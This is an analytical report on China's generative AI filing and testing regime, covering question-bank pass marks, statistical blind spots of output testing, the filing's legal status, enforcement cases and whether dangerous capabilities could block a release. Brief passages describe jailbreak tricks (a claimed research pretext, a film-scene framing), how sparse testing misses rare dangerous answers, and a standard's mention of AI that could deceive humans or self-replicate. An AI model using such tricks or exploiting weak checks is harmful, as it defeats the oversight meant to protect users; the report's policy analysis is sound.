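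The general questions cover all 31 risks. The minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the company again chooses the rest. The 90% mark applies to the model's direct output, before any further processing, so filtering out bad answers afterwards does not improve the score. This fits the practice in Guangdong, where officials ask for a test account with the extra moderation switched off.

A model could avoid unsafe answers by refusing everything, so one of the two refusal marks requires the company to show that the model will discuss China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The company needs at least 20 questions on each topic. It can leave out topics that a specialised model does not deal with, but it then has to include them in the questions the model should refuse.

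Press reports have confused these sets. The 9to5Mac headline *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) describes the whole general bank as questions to refuse. The Financial Times wrote in July 2024 that models should not reject more than 5% of questions, but that limit applies only to the questions they should answer.

The 5% limit is also easier to meet than it looks, because the company writes the questions. It could, for instance, avoid sensitive topics by asking mostly about the Tang dynasty in its history questions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* points out that a model can stay under the limit and still refuse harmless questions close to a sensitive topic.

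### What counts as a pass on paper

Under the 2025 standard, an assessor marks each item as compliant or non-compliant. Model output is one item, so a model that refuses only 94% of the questions it should refuse fails, however well it does on the rest of that item. A few items are optional, such as telling the public which foundation model the service uses. The standard has no formula for combining the items into an overall result.

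Under the 2024 document, a company's report concluded whether the service met the requirements fully, partially or not at all. The pass marks were compulsory, but the minimum sizes of the keyword list and question banks were only recommendations, and missing them did not affect the conclusion. A company that missed a compulsory mark could explain that it had achieved the same effect by other means, or set out a plan for meeting the mark later. If the company prepared the report itself, three people had to sign it: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for the legal side of the assessment.

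Neither version obliges officials to reject a service that misses a pass mark or to accept one that meets them all. Bit Wise calls compliance necessary but not sufficient. That may be slightly too strict a reading of the 2024 document, which left room for a company to file with a "partial" result and a promise to improve.

### What the marks can detect

If the company samples 1,000 answers and 90% must be safe, a model can pass with up to 100 unsafe answers. A sample of this size measures common faults quite well. A model that answers safely 92% of the time would pass about 99 tests in 100, while one that does so 88% of the time would pass about three.

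A fault confined to one subject is much harder to detect, because the standard averages all the risks together and sets no minimum score for any one of them. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on the promotion of terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave an unsafe answer to all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. The refusal test has the same weakness. If a bank of 500 questions has 20 on one risk, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model can get 15 answers wrong and still pass.

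Rare faults are even harder to find. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten of the 1,000 sampled questions concern biology, and that the model gives a dangerous answer to one such question in 200. A test would produce an average of 10 × 1/200 = 0.05 dangerous answers, so about 19 tests out of 20 would find none. If a test did find one, it would count as one of the 100 unsafe answers that the pass mark allows, with the same weight as an insult about someone's home province.

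If a model gave dangerous answers to one in 200 biology questions, testers would need to ask about 600 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If biology stayed at 1% of the test, they would need about 60,000 questions in total. A service with the same fault that received 100,000 biology questions a day would give about 500 dangerous answers in that time.

The 90% pass mark is still reasonable for its main purpose. A regulator that wants fewer rumours and less pornography can tolerate occasional failures, since each does limited harm and the company can correct it after launch. For biological weapons, even one useful answer to the wrong person may be unacceptable. Testers worried about that would write far more questions on the subject and score them separately, which the standard doesn't prohibit.

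### What a model says and what it can do

Even 600 biology questions would only show how the model responds when asked. In an output test like this, the tester sends a question, reads the answer and decides whether it is acceptable. In a capability test, the testers try to find out the most a model can do. They might rephrase a request many times, give the model software tools, set it a task that takes hours, or retrain it to stop refusing. They might then check whether it can break into a practice computer network. To measure uplift, they could compare how well people do on a laboratory task with and without the model's help.

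The two kinds of test can give opposite results. A model that knows a lot about dangerous viruses but has learned to refuse questions about them would get a perfect score on an output test. A weak model that repeats slurs from its training data would fail that test, even though it couldn't help anyone do anything difficult.

Testing outputs is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, since outputs are all that users get, but users can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal. Bit Wise notes that the standard's tests consist of simple questions and answers and do not require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It gives an invented example in which a model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then describes the killings when the user claims to be collecting examples of false foreign reporting. Bit Wise adds that, in practice, commercial Chinese models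 resist tricks this simple, and services usually close a chat after a refusal.

More elaborate tricks may well work. Matt Sheehan told the Wall Street Journal (Woo 2025, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*) that, according to recent testing, Chinese chatbots can be easier to jailbreak than American ones when the user writes in English. Jailbreaking means getting around a model's safeguards, for example by asking how to build a bomb for a scene in a film. He also said that determined users could still trick the Chinese models into giving away dangerous information. Woo also reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. It is hard to see how such models would reach 90% on their direct output unless the downloaded versions differed from the ones the companies had filed or the researchers asked very different questions.

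The 2025 standard goes a little beyond questions and answers. Besides looking for backdoors, companies must monitor what users type for attacks on the model. The standard also suggests that they collect questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs" and use them to improve the model. That comes close to red teaming, but assessors check these requirements by reading technical plans and records, and do not have to attack the model themselves.

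### How the officials' own tests differ

The company itself runs all the tests described so far. It may hire an outside firm to do so, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially no company had done this by 2024. Officials test the model separately, and Bit Wise found no official information on what they test.

The best description of the tests comes from people at AI companies who spoke to the Financial Times for a July 2024 article, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. Officials put large batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI. Many of the questions were about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special CAC team came to its office and carried out the audit in a conference room. The company failed the first time without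 a clear reason, asked other companies for advice, and passed the second time. The process took months. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said.

So CAC staff carry out at least some tests in person. Provincial offices run others through test accounts, and the CAC may have outsourced some as well. It is not known whether all these testers use the same questions.

Officials also seem to expect more than the written minimum, though the reports disagree about how much more:

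| Source of the figure | General questions | Questions to refuse | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | At least 2,000 | At least 500 | At least 95% |
| NetEase's advice to developers | At least 5,000 to 10,000 | No figure | At least 97% |
| Wall Street Journal, July 2024 | 20,000 to 70,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 | No figure |

According to Bit Wise, the games company NetEase says that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard does, but NetEase also sells compliance services, so it has a commercial reason to make the process sound difficult. The Journal's figures, which Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes, came from people familiar with the matter. The figures may describe what officials asked of the largest companies, or of everyone in the first months. By December 2025 the Journal was reporting the standard's figure of 2,000, according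 to 9to5Mac, so either practice has moved closer to the standard or the newspaper took the number from it.

Larger question banks would help catch rare faults if testers used all the questions. In the hypothetical biology example, 20,000 questions would produce one dangerous answer on average, and 70,000 would produce three or four. But the bank would have to include questions about dangerous biology, and the insiders' accounts are mostly about politics.

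Officials keep their questions secret, which frustrates companies but makes those questions a better check than the company's own. A company writes its own question bank and can train its model to answer those questions well, so a high score may partly reflect practice. Companies have responded to the secrecy by paying for help. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the test had created a cottage industry of agencies that prepare AI companies for it, much as tutors prepare American students for the SAT.

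## Is the filing a registration or a licence, and what can the regulator stop?

The generative AI filing is formally a registration, but it works much like a licence, because officials can withhold the filing number until the model satisfies them, and a company that launches without one risks losing the service. After launch, the CAC and other departments can inspect a service, order changes, suspend it, fine the company and get its app removed from stores. These powers apply to services for the public in China and mostly do not cover a company that is training a model or using one internally.

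### Zhang, Sheehan and Bit Wise

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy seem to disagree about whether the filing is a registration or a licence. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) reports lawyers' view that many AI companies are now "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices, instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan writes that officials began to treat registration "more like a licensing regime" in 2023, by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Bit Wise compared the two passages and agreed more with Sheehan, concluding that regulators get access to a model before launch and can keep it offline.

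The disagreement is smaller than it appears from the quotations. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang calls China the first and only country to require a licence for launching such services, and reports that more than 40 models and applications had received one by January 2024. She argues that this licensing system had started to loosen. She bases this on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023, only four months after the Interim Measures took effect.

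Zhang also argues more broadly that China writes its AI rules partly to reassure investors and enforces them gently. She points out that 11 companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, got clearance about two weeks after the Measures took effect, and that the requirement had not seriously delayed any major company. Her evidence is about how often officials refuse clearance, whereas Sheehan is writing about whether they have the power to refuse it. Both could be right, since a regulator can have a strong veto and rarely use it.

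Later accounts from Bit Wise's lawyers, company employees and the Guangzhou guide all describe officials testing models before launch, so they don't support the idea of a general move to mere registration. Zhang's lawyers may have seen an early form of application registration, the simpler procedure that local offices handle.

### What "filing" and "licence" mean in Chinese law

The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. According to Sheehan, Chinese authorities keep such registers for construction projects, published books and even the colour of each car. Authorities normally collect basic information for these registers, Sheehan says, and the registers are "explicitly not licensing systems". A licence (*xuke*) is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Internet companies have long dealt with both, since a non-commercial website only has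 to register while a commercial one needs a licence.

The Administrative Licensing Law has governed licences since 2004. No comparable statute covers filings, although Wang Youhai (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, counted about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations that involve them. According to Wang, a filing obliges people to give officials the information they need for supervision, and should not bar anyone from an activity. Wang criticises "filing-style licences", where officials run a filing as if it were a permission, and the generative AI filing fits that description well.

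The label affects what a company can demand from officials:

| | Licence | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Administrative Licensing Law | Recommendation algorithm provisions of 2022 | Article 17 of the Interim Measures, plus practice |
| Deadline for officials | Normally 20 working days, plus a possible 10; time spent on tests does not count | 30 working days | No published deadline |
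| Reasons | Written reasons for any refusal | Reasons if the papers are incomplete | Comments on what to change, but no clear duty to give reasons |
| Appeal | A refusal must tell the applicant about the right to appeal to a higher authority or sue | No specific provision | No specific provision, and often no formal refusal to challenge |

Article 17 requires providers to file under the 2022 provisions, so one could argue that the rights in the middle column apply to generative AI too. Under Article 25 of those provisions, officials who receive complete papers must accept the filing and issue a number within 30 working days. They can refuse a company only because its papers are incomplete, not because its model answers questions badly. If this were the whole procedure, Zhang's lawyers would be right and the CAC would have no veto. But Article 17 also requires a security assessment "in accordance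 with relevant state provisions", and the testing that companies describe comes from this requirement. The article sets no procedure for the assessment, which gives officials much more discretion.

Under the Licensing Law, national laws and State Council regulations can create a licence, but a departmental rule such as the Interim Measures cannot. Article 23 of the Measures, in AGORA's translation, creates no permit of its own. If the CAC openly called its filing a licence, companies could object that it had no power to create one. Whether or not officials had this in mind, calling it a "filing" avoids that objection, as well as the law's requirements for deadlines and written reasons.

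AI companies may also need real licences, so calling a chatbot "licensed" can be confusing. According to Han Kun, when a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, it told developers that they lacked the necessary licences, including one from the industry ministry. That ministry's permits are separate from the CAC's filing.

### Could a court review it?

Chinese courts generally hear challenges to official acts that affect someone's rights or duties, so a company would first have to show that the filing is such an act. Scholars disagree on whether it is. Wang argues that filing is an administrative act, though one that fits none of the standard categories. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, treats algorithm filing as a factual act, roughly one that records information without changing anyone's legal position. If Liu is right, a court would have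 little to review.

Liu's view fits the old algorithm registry, where a company could file after launch. It is much less convincing for the generative AI filing, because a company clearly loses something when the regulator keeps its finished product off the market by withholding a filing number, whatever lawyers call the act.

Some scholars want to narrow the officials' role. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) proposes that the filing authority should receive documents and check procedure, tell applicants what to correct, and follow clearer review standards for different kinds of algorithm. The CAC would then lose much of its discretion, and probably its veto.

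Another proposal, a model AI law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would instead create an open licensing mechanism for high-risk AI, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. It has no legal effect, but if the legislature adopted something like it, officials could refuse a model outright and would presumably have to say why.

### Blocking a service without refusing it

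For now, officials can stop a launch without issuing a rejection. They can keep sending the model back with comments after each round of testing, so the company never formally fails, as one of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out. No published rule limits the number of rounds.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders may not be able to tell a model stuck in its fifth round from one whose developer never applied.

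A delay can be worse for the company than a formal refusal, which would give it a date, a reason and something to appeal. The Hangzhou company that failed its first audit got no clear reason. In principle a company could sue over the delay, but it would have to persuade a court that officials had a duty to decide by a particular date. The limit of 30 working days in the 2022 provisions applies only once the papers are complete, and officials could argue that an assessment with poor results is incomplete. It is also unclear whether anyone can sue the central CAC. A company that did sue would soon need the same officials to clear its next model.

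Most applicants probably prefer comments to a rejection, though, since they want to launch and the comments tell them what to fix. The informality also has a drawback for the regulator. If a well-connected developer meets every published standard and keeps resubmitting, officials who still dislike the model have no clear legal ground for a final rejection and may find it hard to keep asking for changes.

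Regulators don't have to state a reason for an informal hold, so they could in principle base one on a concern that the test standard doesn't cover. Bit Wise concludes that regulators can block a model over "content control or other safety issues". The claim about content control is based on what insiders said, while the claim about other safety issues is an inference from officials having access and being able to withhold the number.

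### Inspection, correction and suspension

The law is more explicit about services that are already running. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections. They must explain the sources, size and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and provide "necessary technical, data, and other supports". The article does not mention handing over the model itself. Inspectors must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

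Article 21 sets penalties mostly by referring to other laws. Officials first apply the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the law on scientific progress. If none of these laws covers the violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They order the company to suspend the service if it refuses or if "the circumstances are serious", a phrase the Measures do not define.

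This fallback probably covers a company that launches without filing, because none of the Cybersecurity Law's penalty articles mentions an AI filing. If so, the regulator would first order the company to file, and would suspend the service if the company ignored the order. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled services in enforcement sweeps, particularly those that have many users or generate illegal content.

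The largest fines come from another law, the Personal Information Protection Law. White & Case notes that a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue under that law. A company whose chatbot mishandled users' data could therefore be fined far more than one that skipped the filing.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding its first article on AI, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision", in CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

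Article 20 is in a chapter about what the state will support and promote. It requires nothing of companies and has no penalty attached. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reads it as a policy signal that creates no binding duties for developers.

The changes to the penalties have more practical effect. The amendment raised the maximum fine for neglecting network security duties from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other companies, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). These maximums apply only when the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak.

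For AI services the most relevant penalties are in Article 69, on companies that fail to stop or delete prohibited information:

| Seriousness | Fine for the company (yuan) | Fine for the people responsible (yuan) | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | Up to 500,000, at officials' discretion | None | Order to correct, warning, public criticism |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 | Officials may suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke permits or the business licence |
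| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million | Officials must impose a suspension, closure or revocation |

Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, officials can fine a company at once. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* explains that they previously had to show that the company had ignored an order to correct or that the case was aggravated. The law firm HSF Kramer says the amendment also adds closing an app as a sanction. The old law mentioned closing websites, which has limited effect on a chatbot that most people open on their phones.

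Officials can act more quickly under Article 58, which doesn't require them to prove a breach first. If a provincial or higher authority finds that a network poses "relatively significant security risks", it can call in the head of the company for a talk, and the company must then make the changes the authority asks for.

A company facing a fine or closure has better legal protection than one still waiting for its filing number. Fines and closures are administrative penalties, and a separate statute entitles the company to receive a written decision, argue its case and challenge the outcome. A developer therefore gains rights against the regulator by launching its product, which is odd in a system that focuses so heavily on testing before launch.

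### App stores and foreign services

The CAC can also act through app stores. Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law requires stores to stop serving apps that they know contain malicious programs or prohibited information, and Article 69 applies the same scale of fines to a store that fails to do so. The deep synthesis provisions already make stores check for an assessment and filing, so a careful store has good reason to remove a doubtful app before anyone orders it to. Removal stops new downloads from the store but does not by itself shut the website or delete installed copies.

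Foreign services are harder to inspect or fine, so the rules rely on blocking. Article 20 of the Interim Measures covers foreign AI services that break Chinese rules, and Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law covers prohibited information from abroad. In both cases the CAC notifies other bodies, which do the blocking.

The amendment also widened Article 77 from foreign attacks on China's critical infrastructure to any foreign activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity. If the consequences are severe, the police ministry and other departments can freeze the assets of those responsible. An AI system that someone abroad used to break into Chinese networks would come much closer to what the article describes than a foreign chatbot that gives forbidden answers about Chinese history. The chatbot would more likely just be inaccessible.

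### Where the powers stop

Under Article 2, all the powers in the Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, read Article 2 as also excluding enterprise and industry applications that do not directly serve the public. Officials have reportedly gone beyond that limit for some business products, but no one has reported them demanding a filing for a model that only its developer uses.

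The CAC is therefore not guaranteed to see a model until the developer has finished training it, and by then the developer may have used it internally for months. The model may also have customers abroad, since Bit Wise suggests that some companies could launch overseas first while they wait for their filing. Article 7 does cover training to some extent, because it requires providers to use lawful data and lawfully obtained base models, but it applies to them as providers of a public service. It is even less clear how the rules apply to a developer who publishes a model's weights without running a service.

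The Cybersecurity Law applies more widely, to anyone who owns or runs a network in China, including an AI laboratory. The laboratory must guard against intrusions and keep network logs for at least six months, and officials could call in its director under Article 58 if they found serious security risks. But the law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and protecting their data. Officials could therefore use it against a laboratory with poor defences against hackers. They would have to interpret that definition very broadly to use it against a well-defended laboratory because its model was too capable.

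Article 29 comes closer to regulating what a model can do. It bans anyone from supplying programs or tools "specifically used" for network intrusion or data theft, whether or not they offer a public service. The police enforce it, with fines and up to 15 days' detention when the conduct is not a crime. The ban might well cover a model built for hacking, but probably not a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, because hacking is not its specific use.

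Other departments have some say over AI development. In April 2026 the industry ministry and ten other departments issued trial measures on ethics review for AI. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* lists "controllability" among the points for reviewers to consider. These reviews are separate from the CAC's filing.

The CAC might also act without clear legal authority, as DigiChina suspected it did when it stopped DiDi from registering new users. If a laboratory alarmed the leadership, officials could probably intervene. They would rely on the CAC's political influence, because neither the Interim Measures nor the Cybersecurity Law expressly lets it halt a training run.

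## Which services have been delayed, refused or taken down?

Chinese officials have delayed some well-known AI services and acted against thousands of minor ones, but there is no publicly documented case of them stopping a model because of a dangerous capability. The usual grounds are political content, missing filings and missing labels. In Apple's case, trade tensions with the United States may also have played a part.

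The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders learn about delays mostly from leaks and about removals mostly from official totals that name few products.

| Case | Date | Stated ground | Likely ground | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot and other early chatbots wait to open | March to September 2023 | None | The rules were not ready | Firm dates, inferred cause |
| App store removes nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps | July 2023 | Missing licences | The same | The store's message to developers |
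| Hangzhou company fails its first audit | By July 2024 | None that the company understood | Political answers | One anonymous employee |
| Apple's AI features | October 2024 to December 2026 | None known | Foreign technology, content controls, trade tensions | Official dates, press reports on the causes |
| Campaign against AI misuse | From April 2025 | Missing filings, "undressing" tools and other abuses | The same | Official totals |
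| Campaign against AI "chaos" | From April 2026 | Missing filings, weak filters, poisoned data, missing labels | The same | Official totals |
| Jianying, Catbox and Jimeng AI | April 2026 | Missing labels | The same | CAC statement |

### The first chatbots

Baidu presented ERNIE Bot on 16 March 2023, but at first only invited users and business customers could try it. The company opened it to everyone on 31 August. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu (now Z.ai) opened their chatbots the same day, and Alibaba, which had shown its Qwen model in April, followed in September.

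The most likely reason for the wait is that the rules were unfinished. The draft of April 2023 would have required an assessment before any public launch, and the final Interim Measures did not take effect until 15 August. A company that opened its chatbot to the public in May would have had to guess what the final rules would require. Baidu opened its chatbot to the public five and a half months after presenting it, which was 16 days after the Measures took effect. That 16-day gap fits Zhang's view that the requirement had not seriously delayed any major company.

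Companies also had their own reasons to limit access at first, since early chatbots made embarrassing mistakes and cost a lot to run. Google used a waiting list for its Bard chatbot that spring, even though it did not need a Chinese filing number.

### Apple's two-year wait

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, has the best-documented delay of any named product. Apple announced it in June 2024. It launched in the United States that October and in the European Union in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. In China, developers did not get a trial version until 4 November 2026. Apple has confirmed that the public release is due in December with the iOS 27.3 update, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

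Apple first needed a Chinese partner because the OpenAI and Google models it uses elsewhere to supplement its own are not available in China. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local firms. The process would be "simple and straightforward" if they used a Chinese model that officials had already approved, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). Apple talked to several Chinese companies, and Alibaba's chairman confirmed a deal in February 2025.

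Apple and Alibaba submitted several products to the CAC in early 2025, but by June the applications had stalled there amid trade tensions between China and the United States, according to a Financial Times report summarised in iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). If that is right, the CAC can hold back a service for reasons unrelated to how the model answers questions. Content requirements may also have added to the delay. The Next Web reports that Alibaba's model needed a layer that filters answers in real time, and that the CAC's evaluation covers sensitive political and social questions.

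China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Apple's filing number ends in 202506160057. The first eight of those digits look like a date, 16 June 2025. Qwen's number ends in 20230901, which fits its public opening that September. If Apple's digits are also a date, its filing reached some official milestone 13 months before the CAC announced the filing. The milestone could be the acceptance of the papers, which would mean a long review, or the end of the review, which would mean that officials delayed announcing a finished case.

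On 31 March 2026 some iPhone users in mainland China found Apple Intelligence in their settings. Apple blamed a software glitch and withdrew it the same day, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). Launching without clearance could have brought a penalty, but the CAC still cleared the service on 15 July, along with six other phone makers' services. These were the first smartphone-specific models it had cleared, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Huawei and Xiaomi got their clearances on the same day as Apple, so part of Apple's wait may have come from the CAC working out how to handle AI that runs on a phone.

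Even then Apple could not launch, because it also needed the industry ministry to update the network permits for its phones (ChinaTechNews, *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, 2026). In records published in October, the ministry added the filing numbers to the licence for Apple's new foldable iPhone.

Apple's AI tools are due to launch in China about 26 months after their American launch. Apple had no confirmed partner for roughly the first four months, and spent the last five on permits, trials and its own release schedule. The CAC's review could account for up to 17 months in between, though Apple and Alibaba may have spent some of that time revising their products. In The Express Tribune's *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026), Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, blamed "compliance costs" rather than slow research.

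The Chinese version will have 18 features, including live translation of phone calls and tools for summarising messages. It leaves out the new Siri assistant and the image generator Image Playground, and limits text generation. It is unclear whether officials objected to these features or Apple chose not to submit them.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic themselves bar or restrict Chinese users, so the absence of American chatbots from China is not evidence that the CAC refused them.

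### Unfiled services

Many of the services that officials have acted against are small products that never went through the filing. The app store removed ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, before the CAC's own procedure existed, so the removals are weak evidence of how that procedure works.

In April 2025 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. The first targets it listed were products that served the public without completing the filing or registration, and tools that "undress" people in photographs or clone voices without consent. In June the CAC reported that the first stage had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content.

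A second, larger campaign began in April 2026. Its first stage again targeted unfiled models, along with weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning (planting false or harmful material in a model's training data). By 6 July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and 26,000 accounts, and had taken down nine open datasets, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), which summarises the CAC's notice.

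By the end of June 2026, only 1,586 services in China had completed either the filing or the registration, so officials had acted against almost nine times as many products as they had ever cleared. Most of those 14,000 products must have been minor, because China does not have that many serious AI developers. The total also mixes different violations, and the Chinese verb for "dealt with" (*chuzhi*) covers anything from ordering a correction to removing a product, so it is impossible to say how many services officials shut for lack of a filing.

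Provincial offices did much of the enforcement. The Beijing office combined regular patrols with technical screening and checks by the platforms themselves. The Zhejiang office ordered corrections to models' moderation and training data, and the Jiangsu office opened a channel for complaints. Huawei added a check for filings and labels to its app store, so it may now remove an unfiled app before any official looks at it.

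The second stage focused on how people misuse AI, such as by spreading rumours, impersonating others and harming children. *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an automated summary in the OECD's incident database, reports that authorities removed or penalised 2,400 apps and 49,000 accounts, probably as a result of this stage.

### Penalties over labels

The clearest cases from 2026 concern services that were already running. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. On 12 February 2026, the CAC published a batch of cases against platforms that had carried unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert.

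On 28 April the CAC named three products from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, after inspectors found that they did not label AI-generated content effectively (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The products were the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the character-chat app Catbox, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI (Dreamina). The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules, and had the local office handle the case, according to a translation of its notice (GMT8 Press, 2026, *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms*).

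Officials summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the individuals responsible, according to China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). These measures are much milder than the suspensions and closures that the law allows. But the case is unusually good evidence because the CAC itself named the products, the fault and the rules.

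Authorities treated ordinary users more harshly. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), another automated summary, reports that by early May they had removed more than 98,000 social media accounts for posting unlabelled AI videos and other content. The removals did not affect the AI tools those users had used.

### Why nobody knows the failure rate

Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate by 36Kr that about 45% of 305 Chinese models had completed the filing. This estimate does not give a failure rate.

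The estimate implies about 137 filed models and 168 unfiled ones. If research institutions had filed none of their 60 models, the other 108 unfiled models came from companies. Some of these were probably for internal use or business customers, and others were still waiting for a decision.

Models still waiting for a decision could explain about two thirds of the 108. The CAC's total reached 190 in August 2024, about 53 more than 36Kr's figure three months earlier, or roughly 18 a month. If each filing took four months, about 18 × 4 = 72 models would have been waiting at any one time, even if officials eventually accepted them all. The four months are a guess, and the two counts may not be exactly comparable.

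Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many companies applied and what happened to each of them. The CAC publishes neither. In December 2025 it cited more than 700 completed filings as evidence of China's technological progress, according to China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). Even with full records, the rate would depend on what counts as a failure, since a developer that gives up after the fourth round of changes may never have received a refusal.

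The lack of reported refusals is stronger evidence about large companies than about small ones. The press reported Apple's stalled applications within months, and a long hold on a chatbot that Baidu or Alibaba had already announced would probably leak too. But a start-up, or a large company that had kept its model secret, could abandon its filing without anyone noticing.

### Has a dangerous capability ever held up a release?

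No public report describes Chinese officials stopping or postponing a release because a model could, for example, help make a weapon or escape human control. *Regulating open source* (2026), a 25 July briefing by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, comes closest. It mentions Beijing's "willingness to slow model releases" but doesn't name any model whose release was slowed.

The phrase probably refers to plans. On 29 June the State Council had called for better systems for AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) took this to mean that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases". A week later Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). The July briefing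 argues that Beijing cares more about long-term development than about a short-term race to build the best model. A government with those priorities might well accept slower releases, but this argument concerns Beijing's attitude and doesn't show that officials had held back a model.

Events that month also suggest no general hold was in force. On 17 July the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Merits & Tree describes as the world's largest open model at the time. If officials had been stopping models for being too capable, Kimi K3 would have been an obvious one to stop. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* also treated the Party's reaction as a question for the future. It expected that a Chinese laboratory would soon match Claude Mythos, an American model whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House, and asked whether the Party would "similarly panic when the day comes".

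Hacking appears in the record of the 2026 campaign only as misuse by customers. The CAC's July notice says the developer MiniMax had detected and blocked people who were using AI to write viruses and phishing software. The notice presents this as a company meeting its responsibilities and does not suggest that the model should have stayed offline.

The lack of a known case is fairly weak evidence that none has occurred. Specialists who write in English about Chinese AI would be eager to report one, but they could miss a story that appeared only in the Chinese trade press. Officials do not have to say publicly why they are holding up a model, and a company has little to gain from announcing that its model alarmed them.

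Outsiders also have to rule out ordinary causes before attributing a late release to regulators. In November 2026, for instance, Z.ai and Moonshot were reportedly short of chips, which can delay a model.

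## Could a model be refused over self-replication, biological weapons or loss of control?

Officials could probably refuse a model on any of these grounds, because they can withhold a filing number without giving a reason. But neither the Interim Measures nor the current filing standard mentions self-replication, biological weapons or loss of control, and no pass mark covers them. These dangers appear mainly in non-binding documents, above all the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published in three versions since 2024.

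### A warning that disappeared from the filing standard

The filing standard once mentioned these dangers. In the February 2024 version, TC260 told providers to watch for long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". It also asked them to focus on the risk that people would use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

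The passage was in the general provisions and had no test attached. The pass marks counted only the 31 listed risks, which did not include self-replication or weapons. The assessment chapter had sections on training data, generated content and refusals, but none on long-term risks. A company could arguably have complied just by stating that it had considered them.

The drafters of the national standard left even this mild request out of their 2024 draft and did not restore it in the final text of April 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). Concordia AI says the standard focuses on the risks of models already in use.

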